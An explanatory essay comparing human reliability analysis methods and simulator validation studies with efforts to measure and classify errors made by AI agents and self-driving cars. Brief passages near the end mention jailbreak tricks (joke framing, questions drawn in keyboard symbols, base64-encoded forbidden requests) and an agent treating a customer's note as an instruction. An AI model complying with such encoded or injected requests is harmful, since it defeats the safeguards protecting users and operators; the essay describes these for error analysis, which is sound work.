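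The original question mentioned the "AR report", but the report was called "ARA". The model, o1, often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. When the question left out the name, o1 searched more broadly and found the report more often. This was a single task, and the researchers changed the question as well as the labels, so the result isn't a general multiplier for poor labelling. But an analyst who applied a human multiplier here would have wrongly predicted that o1 would make more errors.

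A human multiplier would not transfer to a machine even if a condition harmed both kinds of operator, because it compares people under poor conditions with people under good ones. SPAR-H's multiplier of 5 for high complexity, for example, compares operators facing six alarms with operators facing three. Sonnet 5's estimated multiplier for 40 rules instead of 10 is about 5.5, but the similarity is a coincidence, since the figure would change with 20 rules or a different model.

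Multipliers don't transfer reliably between machines either, since moving the rules had opposite effects on different machines. Pan and colleagues recommend that developers who change the model, the prompt or a tool retest whatever the change might affect. A catalogue of machine errors should therefore record the model, prompt, tools and task used to measure each multiplier.

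## How accurate the predictions are, for people and for machines

HRA produces forecasts, which can be tested by comparing them with what operators later do. In 1990, almost thirty years after THERP first appeared, Alan Swain wrote that there were hardly any such tests. Researchers have since carried out several and have begun to run similar tests on AI systems.

### Estimating known error rates

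Kirwan, Kennedy and colleagues (1997) ran the best-known early test, reported in *The validation of three human reliability quantification techniques*. They asked 30 British practitioners to estimate the error probabilities of 30 tasks without seeing the known values, which gave about 900 estimates. Ten practitioners used THERP, ten used HEART, and ten used JHEDI, a quicker method from the British nuclear reprocessing industry.

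On average, 72 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the real value, and 38 per cent were within a factor of three. *Estimating the impact of label design on reducing the risk*, a later study of medicine labels that used HEART, gives a range of 60 to 87 per cent for estimates within a factor of ten, or 18 to 26 of the 30 tasks. The estimates of 23 practitioners correlated significantly with the real values. Kirwan and colleagues took these results as support for all three methods.

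A factor of ten is a generous margin. If the real probability is 0.01, any estimate from 0.001 to 0.1 counts as a hit. If the real values were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.0001 and 1, someone who wrote down 0.01 for every task would be within a factor of ten half the time. The practitioners did better than that, but their 72 per cent is less impressive than it first appears. The correlations are stronger evidence, because someone who gave the same estimate for every task would produce no correlation.

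### Predicting crews in a simulator

The Kirwan study tested only numerical predictions. A larger project also tested whether analysts could predict why operators would have trouble. *The International HRA Empirical Study* (NRC, 2014) describes how 14 licensed crews dealt with simulated accidents at a research laboratory in Halden, Norway, while 13 teams of analysts predicted the results with various methods, including HEART, SPAR-H, CREAM and ATHEANA. The crews didn't know what accidents to expect. The staff who analysed the crews' performance hadn't seen the predictions, and the group that assessed the predictions finished reviewing them before learning how the crews had done.

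The crews faced two kinds of accident, each in an easy and a complex version. In one, a tube burst inside a steam generator, and the crew had to work out which generator was leaking and isolate it. All 14 crews did so in the easy version. In the complex version, the radiation readings that would normally reveal the leak had failed, and seven crews didn't isolate the generator as required.

The teams predicted widely different error probabilities for the same action, although they had all received detailed descriptions of the accidents and strict definitions of failure. Some teams gave low probabilities for the actions that crews found hardest. The predicted order of difficulty was often wrong, and several teams gave very easy and very hard actions probabilities that differed by less than a factor of ten.

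No method's predictions were consistently too high or too low. Regulators often use a method for a first screening because they assume it is inherently pessimistic, and they then treat any action that passes as safe to ignore. The results don't support that assumption for any of the methods tested.

Some of the optimism arose because analysts tended to assume that once a crew had diagnosed the accident and opened the right emergency procedure, following it would be enough. But crews kept interpreting and deciding as they worked, and different crews took different paths through the same procedure. In one accident, two of the three water-level readings that should have prompted emergency cooling were wrong. Some crews watched the levels but were so absorbed in the procedure for restoring the water supply that they didn't consider whether the readings made sense.

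The study also tested THERP's dependence model. Crews were supposed to start emergency cooling before the steam generators boiled dry. Most analysis teams assumed that crews who missed this deadline would probably also fail to start cooling before the core was damaged. But every crew that missed the deadline started cooling in time to prevent core damage. They had received new information in the meantime, which is not among the factors THERP usually uses to assign high dependence, such as the same people using the same procedure. The NRC concluded that every method needs a much better treatment of dependence.

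Fourteen crews are too few to check small probabilities. When none of the 14 fails, the result rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure probabilities above about 19 per cent. Predictions of 0.001 and 0.1 would both be consistent with that result. The study is therefore a much better test of predictions for hard actions than for easy ones.

### Different analysts, same method

With one exception, each method in the international study had a single team, so a poor prediction could have been the fault of the method or of the people using it. The evaluation also left repeatability aside. An American follow-up gave four methods to two teams each, and a ninth team used a hybrid. As Liao, Forester and colleagues (2014) report in *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study*, the analysts could also visit the plant, watch a crew train and interview the instructors. Four crews then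 worked through three accidents, which provided data on four actions:

| Accident | Crews that failed | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of cooling water and pump seal water | 4 of 4 | Very difficult |
| Loss of feedwater, then a burst tube (action 1C) | 3 of 4 | Difficult |
| Loss of feedwater, then a burst tube (action 1A) | 0 of 4 | Fairly difficult to difficult |
| Burst tube without complications | 0 of 3 | Easy |

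Most methods ranked the actions correctly by difficulty, apart from some errors in ordering the two hardest. For most actions, estimates from teams using the same method differed by about a factor of ten or less. SPAR-H was less consistent than the other three. One of the larger discrepancies arose because a team misunderstood what counted as failure.

Many teams again underestimated how likely crews were to fail at the hardest action. All the teams agreed on which action was easiest, but a couple gave it a far lower failure probability than the others did. Liao and colleagues suggest that HRA has no agreed starting value for the probability of failure in good conditions. Too few crews took part in the simulator runs to show which estimates were right.

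A factor of ten within one method is still large. It separates an operator who fails once in 50 attempts from one who fails once in five. Liao and colleagues trace the differences mainly to decisions that the methods leave to the analyst:

- how finely to divide the task
- how much time to allow for each step, which can greatly change the result if the crew has little to spare
- whether to credit the crew with noticing and correcting its errors
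- which performance shaping factors apply, and how strongly, when their definitions overlap

More detailed analysis didn't reliably improve the predictions. Some teams studied an accident in more depth than their method required and understood it better, but they had no agreed way to convert what they learned into a probability, so they adjusted the method by judgement.

The American results were somewhat better than the international ones. Several of the analysts had taken part in the earlier study or knew its results, and they may have found American crews easier to predict. The plant visits may also have helped, but the comparison doesn't separate these explanations.

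### Objections to the numbers

Swain's 1990 article listed six respects in which HRA was "less than adequate". Useful data on human performance were scarce. Experts asked to judge probabilities had not shown that they agreed with one another or that their estimates were right. Nobody had worked out how to adjust simulator results to real plants. There was almost no proof that HRA predicted real events accurately. Some methods relied on doubtful assumptions about how people behave. The methods also dealt poorly with some important influences, such as management and culture.

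The later studies partly addressed the fourth point, but they confirmed several of the others. In 2006 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices* listed two frequent criticisms of the field, that practitioners treat human performance inconsistently and that methods rest on different assumptions, which can lead to different results. Both simulator studies later found examples of these problems.

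Swain thought HRA needed better data and methods, but other critics think its basic question is wrong. Read, Shorrock and colleagues (2021), in *State of science*, trace this view to a 1983 conference paper in which Erik Hollnagel questioned whether "human error" exists as a distinct phenomenon. He proposed studying how people make decisions and why their performance varies. In his later work on CREAM, Hollnagel argued that context largely determines how reliable an action is, so it makes little sense to give the action a probability and then correct that number for context.

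Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, contrasted an "old view", in which error causes accidents, with a "new view", in which error is a symptom of deeper trouble in the system. Read and colleagues conclude from the new view that dividing a complex system into parts and giving each part a failure rate can miss what matters most, because accidents emerge from interactions between people, equipment and organisations.

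This objection is strongest where the outcome depends on many people adjusting to one another, and weaker for a well-defined task with a stable interface, such as reading a dial. Even there, assigning an error probability to the operator can hide a fault in the equipment.

### What rankings and weak points are good for

Defenders of HRA reply that an analysis can be useful even if its probabilities are wrong. It may still show which task is riskiest and why, which is often all an engineer needs to decide what to fix.

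Read and colleagues describe an example that predates HRA. In 1942 the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis investigated why B-17 bomber pilots so often retracted the landing gear instead of the flaps when landing. The two switches were identical, next to each other, and used one after the other. Chapanis attached a small rubber wheel to one and a wedge to the other, and the errors virtually disappeared. He needed to know where and why the errors occurred, but not how probable they were.

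The simulator studies only partly support the reply. Rankings were mostly right in the American study but often wrong in the international one. The evidence on identifying weak points is also mixed. Some international teams correctly identified what would give crews trouble but didn't raise the error probability to match. Their written analysis would have helped the plant more than their numbers. In the American study, some teams produced reasonable probabilities without identifying everything that affected the crews, especially for easy actions. A plant that relied on those analyses to make improvements would have overlooked some of the causes.

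A plant can use a ranking to decide whether to improve the display or the procedure first, but not to show that the chance of core damage is below a legal limit, because that calculation needs absolute probabilities. An analyst who defends HRA by pointing to its rankings should therefore not use its numbers to show that a plant meets such a limit.

### Predicting success from the demands of a task

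For machines, an analyst can usually measure the error rate instead of predicting it. But a developer may want to know how a model will do on a task nobody has tried. An average score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, is a poor guide if the new task makes different demands.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposed rating each question's demands directly on 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5. Some scales describe abilities, such as logical reasoning or attention, others describe areas of knowledge, such as the natural sciences, and a few describe features such as how unusual the question is. The language model GPT-4o used written definitions of each level to rate about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks.

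The researchers then had 15 language models answer the questions. For each scale, they plotted how a model's success rate fell as the demand rose, and defined the model's ability as the level of demand at which it succeeded half the time. This resembles METR's time horizon, but uses 18 measures of difficulty instead of one. To predict individual answers, they trained a separate statistical model on the ratings and the results. It uses a new question's 18 ratings to estimate the chance that a particular language model will answer correctly.

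Microsoft Research, which took part in the work, put the accuracy at about 88 per cent for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The demand ratings also gave better predictions than methods that worked directly from the question text, and the advantage was greatest for task types and benchmarks left out of the training.

The approach has the same structure as SPAR-H, but Zhou and colleagues fitted their weights to thousands of measured results, while SPAR-H's developers mostly derived theirs from THERP's tables.

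The 88 per cent can't be compared with Kirwan's 72 per cent, which concerned estimates of probabilities rather than predictions of single outcomes. The 88 per cent also needs a baseline, because if a model answers 80 per cent of questions correctly, someone who always predicts success will be right 80 per cent of the time. For an operator that fails once in 100 attempts, always predicting success would be 99 per cent accurate but would miss every failure. For reliable operators, the useful test is whether tasks given a 1 per cent chance of failure fail about 1 per cent of the time.

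The questions in the test were also much shorter than an agent's tasks. The method doesn't represent one error making the next more likely, or an agent recovering after a failed test. A new model also has to answer a large set of rated questions before anyone can use demand ratings to predict its results on new tasks.

Field data could provide a further check, as accident records do for plants, but only if someone records how much work the agents did. Pan and colleagues use published AI incidents to classify causes but not to calculate rates, because the reports don't record how much the systems were used. They propose registries that would also record how many systems are in use and how many hours they work or tool calls they make.

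### Consistency from run to run

A prediction for an agent is harder to use if the agent succeeds at a task today and fails it tomorrow. To measure this, Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and calculated a consistency score:

consistency = (2p − 1)², averaged over all tasks

Here p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at the task. The score is 1 if all five runs have the same result, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if two differ from the other three. An agent that always fails therefore scores 1, which the researchers intended because they wanted to measure consistency separately from ability.

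Scores were low to modest for all 15 models, and the newest ones were not reliably better. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. The runs used settings meant to remove randomness wherever the provider allowed it, so agents may be even less consistent at ordinary settings.

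These results seem to conflict with the analysis of METR's data, where in 83 per cent of cases repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, which would give a score of at least 0.83. But the tasks were different. METR's tasks range from a few minutes to many hours, so many of them will be clearly easy or clearly impossible for a given agent. Consistency depends on the tasks as well as the agent, so a score from one set of tasks can't be applied to another.

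Agents also tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, so a single THERP event tree may not describe all of an agent's runs. The Halden crews caused a similar difficulty when they took different paths through the same procedure. The analyst can draw a tree for each common path and weight it by how often the agents or crews take it.

### Whether agents can tell that they have failed

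Rabanser and colleagues also asked each agent, after it finished a task, how confident it was that it had succeeded, and compared the answers with the results in two ways. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the success rate. A perfectly calibrated agent succeeds at 80 per cent of the tasks on which it reports 80 per cent confidence. Discrimination is how well an agent's confidence distinguishes its successes from its failures. It is measured by pairing successes with failures and counting the share of pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success.

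An agent can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence doesn't indicate which tasks it got wrong. This happens, for example, when it succeeds at 70 per cent of its tasks and reports 70 per cent confidence every time.

Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination has generally improved on the simulated customer service tasks but not on the general research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Developers need discrimination to decide which results a person should check. Suppose an agent fails 100 of 1,000 tasks and staff have time to check 200. If they choose at random, they will find about 20 failures. If they choose the 200 in which the agent was least confident, they will find more only if it tends to be less confident on the tasks it fails.

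The agents gave their confidence at the end, so the experiment tested whether they could recognise a failure rather than foresee one. In HRA terms, their stated confidence is a possible source of recovery. An agent that could recognise its failures only afterwards would be of limited help with irreversible actions, such as deleting files or sending a payment.

The customer service results come from only 26 tasks. The original set had 50, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them, such as wrong answer keys. When Rabanser and colleagues compared the full set with the corrected one, calibration improved most clearly. If the answer key was wrong, an agent that had solved a task and reported high confidence was marked wrong, which made it look overconfident.

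### How far people and models agree on an error

Anyone who counts errors depends on labels of this kind, and the usual check is to have two judges label the same cases independently. Simple percentage agreement is misleading, because two judges will agree on some cases by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In an invented example, two people read 200 agent runs, and each marks 120 as failed. They agree on 178 runs, or 89 per cent. If they had each picked their 120 at random, they would still have agreed 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Kappa is therefore (0.89 − 0.52) ÷ 0.48, or 0.77.

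Rahman and colleagues report that value for two people judging whether a run contained a mistake. Kappa was 0.73 for the pair's judgments of which step contained the first mistake. People can therefore locate errors in long runs fairly reliably, but one reader is not enough.

The two language models' kappas were lower for the type of error, at 0.66 for the family and 0.30 for the exact category. If both models used the families in their published proportions, they would agree by chance about 28 per cent of the time, so a kappa of 0.66 means they agreed on the family for roughly three mistakes out of four. Chance agreement on the exact category must be much lower. If it is 5 per cent, the models chose the same category for about one mistake in three, which is less than half of the mistakes where they agreed on the family.

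These figures probably make the models look better than they are. People had already marked which steps were wrong, so the models only had to classify them. Both models were also versions of Google's Gemini, so they may agree because they misread steps in the same way. Kappa measures only agreement, so it can be high even when both judges are wrong. Rahman and colleagues don't report how well people agree on the categories, so it's unclear whether the low figure is due mainly to the models or to the category definitions.

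The definitions are probably part of the problem. A model choosing between "retrieval failure" and "ignored evidence" is in much the same position as a SPAR-H analyst deciding whether a crew's difficulty was complexity or lack of time. In both cases the categories overlap, so careful judges can reach different answers from the same facts.

An error probability can't be more precise than the labels used to calculate it. If two judges put the same mistake in different categories two times in three, the rate for any one category depends heavily on who did the labelling. Until agreement improves, a catalogue should give probabilities only for broad families of errors. It can still list finer categories, since they help readers recognise an error and think of remedies.

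A cataloguer can find out which categories are safe to count by tabulating the pairs that judges most often confuse. Some pairs will need clearer definitions and others should become one category. It also helps to use a program instead of judges for anything a program can determine. Rahman and colleagues' models agreed on whether a mistake fell in the first, middle or last third of a run with a kappa of 0.81, though dividing the step number by the length of the run would have settled every case.

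## What the human catalogue owes to shared human cognition

Even a forecast that is accurate only to within a factor of ten depends on operators being similar. The Handbook gives a probability of 0.001 for misreading a digital display, and an analyst may apply it to an operator nobody has tested. This is reasonable because people have much in common that HRA methods rarely need to state.

### Why one table can serve many operators

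People make the same errors because they share limits of attention and memory and rely on habit. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason describes a game of quick questions with the answers oak, croak, joke, cloak and smoke. When players are then asked for the white of an egg, nearly everyone says "yolk". Even a reader who knows better can feel tempted to give that answer. Analysts rely on this similarity between people when they walk through a procedure and ask where they would go wrong themselves.

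The same thing happens at work. British studies of trains passing red signals found that a very large share of the incidents happened at relatively few signals. Reason concludes that badly placed or hard-to-see signals cause more of the problem than careless drivers do.

Swain and Guttmann put bounds around each probability in their tables to cover differences between operators and conditions, as well as the analyst's uncertainty. With an error factor of 3, the upper bound is nine times the lower one. Hiring and training help keep a plant's operators within that range.

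Human traits also change slowly. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, checked HEART's multipliers against 30 years of research. They reviewed about 25,000 papers and kept the 180 with usable error data, at least ten participants per condition, and participants representative of working people. They left 32 of the 38 error-producing conditions unchanged. The largest revision raised the multiplier from 1.2 to 3 for displays and procedures with inconsistent meanings.

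This support is weaker than it sounds, because Williams devised HEART and the review kept a multiplier if no new evidence contradicted it. But the review found no sign that human operators had fundamentally changed since the 1980s. Even age has only a modest effect. The revised multiplier for recall, recognition and detection tasks is 1.16 per decade, so a 65-year-old would make about 1.8 times as many errors as a 25-year-old.

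### Copies, versions and different models

When a company runs 100 copies of one model, the copies don't make errors independently, as 100 workers might. Suppose each of 100 clerks independently has a 1 per cent chance of misunderstanding a tax rule. On average one clerk will get it wrong, and the chance that all of them do is practically zero. Now suppose the company runs 100 copies of a model that has a 1 per cent chance of misapplying the rule. The average is still one wrong copy in 100, but there is a 1 per cent chance that every copy gets the rule wrong, and otherwise none do.

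Real copies are less uniform than this, since a model's output can vary from run to run, but a bias in the model affects all of them. Swain and Guttmann describe a safety-minded inspector who rejects sound welds close to the limit, and a production-minded one who accepts welds slightly below it. In a mixed team, these biases partly cancel out. If copies of one model inspected every weld, all the errors could be in the same direction. But the developer could correct the bias in every copy at once, whereas a plant has to retrain its inspectors one by one.

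An error probability measured on one model may also be wrong for another, even though models from different companies often give the same wrong answers. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares how often models obey a rule in a single request with how often they obey it in every one of ten closely related requests. For rules about the number of words, GPT-5 fell from 96 to 88 per cent, while Qwen3-32B, a smaller model from Alibaba, fell from 83 to 40 per cent. Qwen therefore failed five times as often as GPT-5 on the stricter measure.

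A fivefold difference would fit within THERP's usual bounds, but those bounds describe a known population that will also supply next year's operators. A future model may have a new design and new training, so it could fall far outside the spread among existing models.

A model can change considerably between versions. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that error rates rose on all four sets of questions after researchers retrained several models to sound warmer. The rise was 8.6 percentage points on medical questions and 4.9 points on general knowledge. The average relative increase was about 60 per cent, or a multiplier of 1.6. A customer who noticed only the friendlier tone would have no reason to suspect that the old error probabilities were out of date.

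### When a person's sense of difficulty misleads

Imagining oneself in the operator's place is also less useful when the operator is a machine. In a 2024 study in *Nature*, Lexin Zhou and colleagues compared the performance of several families of language models with people's judgements of difficulty, on tasks such as addition, anagrams and geography. The models generally did better on what people found easy, but they made errors at every level of difficulty. The larger and more heavily trained models also tended to give plausible wrong answers to questions that earlier ones had avoided, and people who checked the answers often overlooked the errors.

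Those models are now several generations old. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) later tested models on simple tasks where the leading ones already scored close to the maximum. The researchers removed ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys, then checked every remaining error by hand. On eight of the 14 question sets, these faults had caused at least three-quarters of the apparent errors. Much of the models' reputation for failing at easy things may therefore have come from faulty tests. Still, almost every model made some real mistakes on almost every set.

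The models in that test date from early 2025 or earlier, and their successors probably make fewer such errors. But agents have also failed at easy jobs, such as the comment-writing task in METR's tests.

A human sense of difficulty is a reasonable first guess at which tasks a machine will fail, but a poor reason to leave a step out of the analysis. HRA analysts save time by screening out actions that a trained person would hardly ever get wrong. If they screened a machine's task this way, they might remove steps where the machine is unexpectedly weak. An analyst who has a log of the machine's runs can instead sample a few hundred of the steps that look easy and count the errors.

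### The case that machine mistakes differ in kind

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that AI errors differ from human ones in their weirdness, not their frequency or severity. Human mistakes tend to occur at the edge of a person's knowledge. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and will often admit to not knowing calculus. They write that a language model may be as likely to fail at calculus as to propose that cabbages eat goats, and that it is equally confident either way.

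Their claim that AI errors come at "seemingly random times" would be wrong without the word "seemingly". In METR's data, an agent's repeated runs at the same task agreed more often than they would have if errors were random. Errors also depend on things a human observer would not think to check, such as how probable the right answer is as a piece of text. Researchers can find and record such patterns even though they are unfamiliar. If errors were truly random, a catalogue could record only their rate.

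*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) gives some support to the claim about confidence. It compared models with a stronger one, word by word. After a model made something up, its measure of uncertainty returned to normal almost at once, but the risk of further errors lasted up to 23 times as long. The larger models began their answers with better knowledge but deteriorated more as they went on. This is a single-author preprint, and its results on how risk grew with size cover only models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about today's leading models. Calibration has also improved in recent models, so the contrast with people is less sharp than it was.

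Schneier and Sanders also consider which safeguards against human error would work for AI. They mention that casinos rotate dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long, and that surgical teams count instruments before closing a patient. Replacing one copy of a model with another would achieve nothing, but counting instruments would work as well for a surgical robot as for a surgeon, because the count checks the result, whatever caused the mistake.

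Asking the same question many times in slightly different words and combining the answers is a safeguard that suits machines better than people, who would not tolerate it. It helps only if the wrong answers vary. Simple repetition would do little for a model that fails the same task every time, so the rewording is probably more useful than the repetition.

They also suggest training models to make more human-like mistakes, by penalising unintelligible ones more heavily. Human intuition would then be a better guide to where a model might fail. But the mistakes might become harder to catch, since a checker is more likely to notice a claim that cabbages eat goats than a plausible wrong date.

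### Errors learned from people

Some AI errors resemble human ones. Schneier and Sanders point out that small changes in wording can alter a model's answer, as they alter people's answers in opinion polls. Models also tend to guess familiar place names such as "America" when asked about more exotic locations, much as people rely on whatever comes to mind first. Some of the tricks that get models to break their rules also work on people, such as claiming that a forbidden request is just a joke, but others would not fool a person, such as spelling out a dangerous question in pictures made of keyboard symbols.

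Models could acquire such errors from their training text, which people wrote. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites several studies in which models repeated false statements from their training data. Models can also resemble people in how they reason. People are more likely to accept a bad argument if they believe its conclusion. For example, many accept "all flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers", although the same reasoning would imply that horses are flowers, since horses need water too. In 2024, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found that the language models they tested also reasoned more accurately when logic and common belief agreed.

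These findings show that machine errors are not wholly unlike human ones. But the resemblance is selective, so the human catalogue is not a safe guide to machine errors. People write down their beliefs, including false ones, but seldom record slips such as reaching for the wrong switch. Models might therefore inherit people's misconceptions more readily than their slips, though this remains a conjecture.

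The resemblance may also be temporary. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes that later stages of training reduce common misconceptions and belief in conspiracy theories. A bias that may stay with a person for life may last in a model only until the next release.

Some problems are hard for any operator. For certain problems, there are mathematical limits on how fast any ordinary computer program can find a solution. If human and machine schedulers both fail to find the best of a trillion possible timetables, their shared failure is evidence that the problem is hard, not that they share cognition.

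### Error form and error mechanism

Two operators can make the same error for different reasons. A person asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier may say "lead" because lead is a heavy material. A model may give the same answer because the question differs from most of its training text. Hollnagel classified errors using two terms from genetics, "phenotype" for an error's form and "genotype" for its mechanism.

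*A task-based taxonomy of erroneous human behavior* (Bolton, 2017) lists Hollnagel's nine simplest forms of erroneous action. Four concern starting or finishing an action too early or too late. The others are omitting an action, repeating the last one, jumping ahead, jumping back, and inserting an action that was not in the plan. More complicated forms combine these. Reversing two steps, for example, is a skip followed by a jump back.

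In an invented example, an agent handles orders for a shop. It should check the stock, charge the customer's card, and send a confirmation:

| Form | What the log shows | Possible explanation for a person | Possible explanation for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | No confirmation | An interruption | The software had cut the instruction from the context |
| Repetition | Two charges | A mistimed check on progress | The payment tool returned no receipt |
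| Reversal | A charge before the stock check | A mistimed check on progress | The instructions mentioned payment first |
| Intrusion | A changed delivery address | Habit from a more familiar task | The agent took a customer's note as an instruction |

An analyst can complete the second column for any operator, and a program could fill in much of it. The last two columns contain hypotheses. The human explanations come from Reason's account of attention, which Bolton summarises. Decades of research make them plausible starting points for people, but no comparable research supports them for the agent. A shop that responded to the agent's double charges by reducing interruptions would be applying a remedy meant for people.

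Bolton notes that Hollnagel's forms of error require a correct plan to compare the action against. This makes the form harder to record when an agent chooses its own steps, because several orders may be acceptable and a harmless change of order shouldn't count as an error. The analyst can handle this by specifying only the constraints that matter, such as checking the stock before taking the money.

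Some forms of error also require a body. *Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM)*, a summary of Hollnagel's method, lists using too much force and moving too short a distance. These apply to a robot arm or a car, but not to an agent that only edits files.

Designers can rarely work out what to change from the form of an error alone. Bolton tries to connect the form to a cause by identifying where an action departs from the task and which piece of information the person failed to attend to. With an agent, the analyst can run an experiment instead of assuming a failure of attention. If an agent charges a customer twice, and the second charge disappears when the payment tool returns a receipt, the missing receipt contributed to the error, whatever happened inside the model.

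### A worked example from driving

Driving shows what can go wrong when an analyst moves from a human error catalogue to a forecast about machines. Between 2005 and 2007, investigators for NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, examined 5,470 crashes, weighted to represent about 2.2 million. They normally assigned each crash one "critical reason", meaning the immediate reason for the event that led to it. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2015) attributes 94 per cent of these reasons to drivers:

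| Type of driver error | Share of driver-related crashes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 41% | Inattention, distraction, poor lookout |
| Decision | 33% | Driving too fast for conditions, misjudging a gap |
| Performance | 11% | Overcorrecting, poor steering |
| Non-performance | 7% | Falling asleep |
| Other | 8% | |

NHTSA warns against reading the figures to mean that removing the driver would prevent 94 per cent of crashes, because the critical reason is often just the last failure in a chain, and is neither the cause of the crash nor a finding of fault.

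*Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety* (Mueller, 2022) describes a crash from the survey in which a Toyota going downhill round a bend in the rain slid on standing water and hit a utility pole. Investigators gave the worn-out rear tyres as the critical reason and listed the wet road and the car's speed as associated factors, although the car was travelling near the speed limit. Counting one reason per crash makes this a vehicle failure, but better tyres, a slower driver or a dry road might each have prevented the crash.

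In *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, used the same survey to estimate which crashes automation would prevent. They sorted each crash's contributing factors into sensing, predicting, planning, execution and incapacitation, and allowed a crash to have several. They assumed that self-driving cars would see better than people and would never be distracted, drunk or asleep, but would otherwise make the same decisions as human drivers.

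On that assumption, automation would prevent the 23 per cent of crashes that involved only sensing errors and the 10 per cent that involved incapacitation, or about a third in total. Recognition errors were the critical reason in about 39 per cent of all crashes. That figure is much higher than 23 per cent partly because a car with perfect vision might still crash if it was going too fast.

PAVE (2020), a coalition that promotes public education about automated vehicles, objected that developers can program cars never to speed or break traffic laws. It blamed those behaviours for another 38 per cent of crashes and put the preventable share at 72 per cent. The 38 points appear to be the sum of Mueller's figures for speeding (23 per cent) and illegal manoeuvres (15 per cent). Some crashes involved more than one planning error, so this sum may count a few twice. PAVE's estimate also assumes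 that removing one factor always prevents the crash. The Toyota might have slid off the road even if a computer had kept it to the speed limit.

Changing one assumption about how the machine makes decisions therefore more than doubles the preventable share. The survey can't show which assumption is right because it contains no machines. The survey also left out crashes between midnight and 6 a.m., when sleepy and drunk drivers are probably more common, so the share due to incapacitation may be too low.

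Both estimates also leave out the crashes that automation would add. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) acknowledges that even the one-third figure depends on sensors that work perfectly and systems that never malfunction. Suppose human drivers would have 1,000 crashes. If automation prevented all 330 in the two categories, 670 would remain. If it prevented only 90 per cent of those 330 and caused 100 new crashes, 803 would remain, a reduction of about 20 per cent instead of 33.

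The human error types can still describe a machine's crash. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. According to IIHS, the automated system first had difficulty identifying her, then didn't predict that she would cross its path, and finally failed to take the right evasive action. An analyst could record these as errors of sensing, predicting and execution. But in a human driver, a sensing error suggests distraction or poor visibility. The IIHS analysts had removed distraction from their forecast because computers don't suffer from it, yet the system still failed, by some other mechanism, to recognise a pedestrian in time.

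Crash records are a particularly poor place to look for such mechanisms. They cover the situations that people handled badly and omit the far more numerous ones that people handled without trouble. If a machine fails at something that human drivers almost always get right, such as recognising a person in an unusual place, that kind of failure will hardly appear in the human data. To estimate how often machines fail in this way, an analyst needs records of automated vehicles' crashes and near misses, along with the distance they drove and the conditions they drove in.

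## Attempts to catalogue machine errors on the human template

An analyst with good records of machine errors still needs categories to sort them into. Several researchers have borrowed these from HRA and accident investigation. Some classify the AI system's own errors, while others look at the people who built it or work beside it.

### Four functions from the nuclear control room

Ezell and colleagues wanted to help investigators explain incidents involving AI agents. A 2025 draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asked developers for a root cause analysis of serious incidents, but the EU had not described how to carry one out. Besides their list of contributing conditions, Ezell and colleagues sort an agent's own errors by four functions. They illustrate these with a coding assistant that has to add the payment service Stripe to a web application:

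| Function | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Observation | Overlooks a route that already exists in the code and plans a duplicate |
| Understanding | Doesn't recognise that subscriptions require repeated billing |
| Decision-making | Builds its own form for card details instead of using Stripe's safer one |
| Action | Writes the code without proper error handling |

Ezell and colleagues credit this grouping to "Xing et al. (2017)", almost certainly part of the NRC's IDHEAS project, which Jing Xing helped manage. According to the NRC, the project's method for reactors operating at power is based on an earlier review of research into human cognition. In that review, the NRC divides an operator's work into detecting and noticing, understanding and sensemaking, decision-making, action, and teamwork. Ezell and colleagues use the first four almost unchanged and leave out teamwork.

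Omitting teamwork simplifies the scheme but leaves no obvious place for an error that arises between agents. If one agent reports that it has backed up a database and another deletes the original before the backup finishes, each may have acted sensibly on the information it had.

Ezell and colleagues also wrote their own list of causes under each function. The causes include planning to use a tool that the agent can't access and giving a user's request priority over the developer's instructions. Some entries still sound human, such as getting distracted from a goal, but the researchers stress that the categories describe observable flaws and don't imply a human-like mental state.

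A model's behaviour often doesn't reveal which function failed. For example, some models comply with a forbidden request if the user encodes it in base64, a standard way of representing data as text. Ezell and colleagues call this a failure of understanding, because the model doesn't recognise the request as malicious. But a model that carries out the request must have decoded it, so an investigator could equally call this a failure of decision-making.

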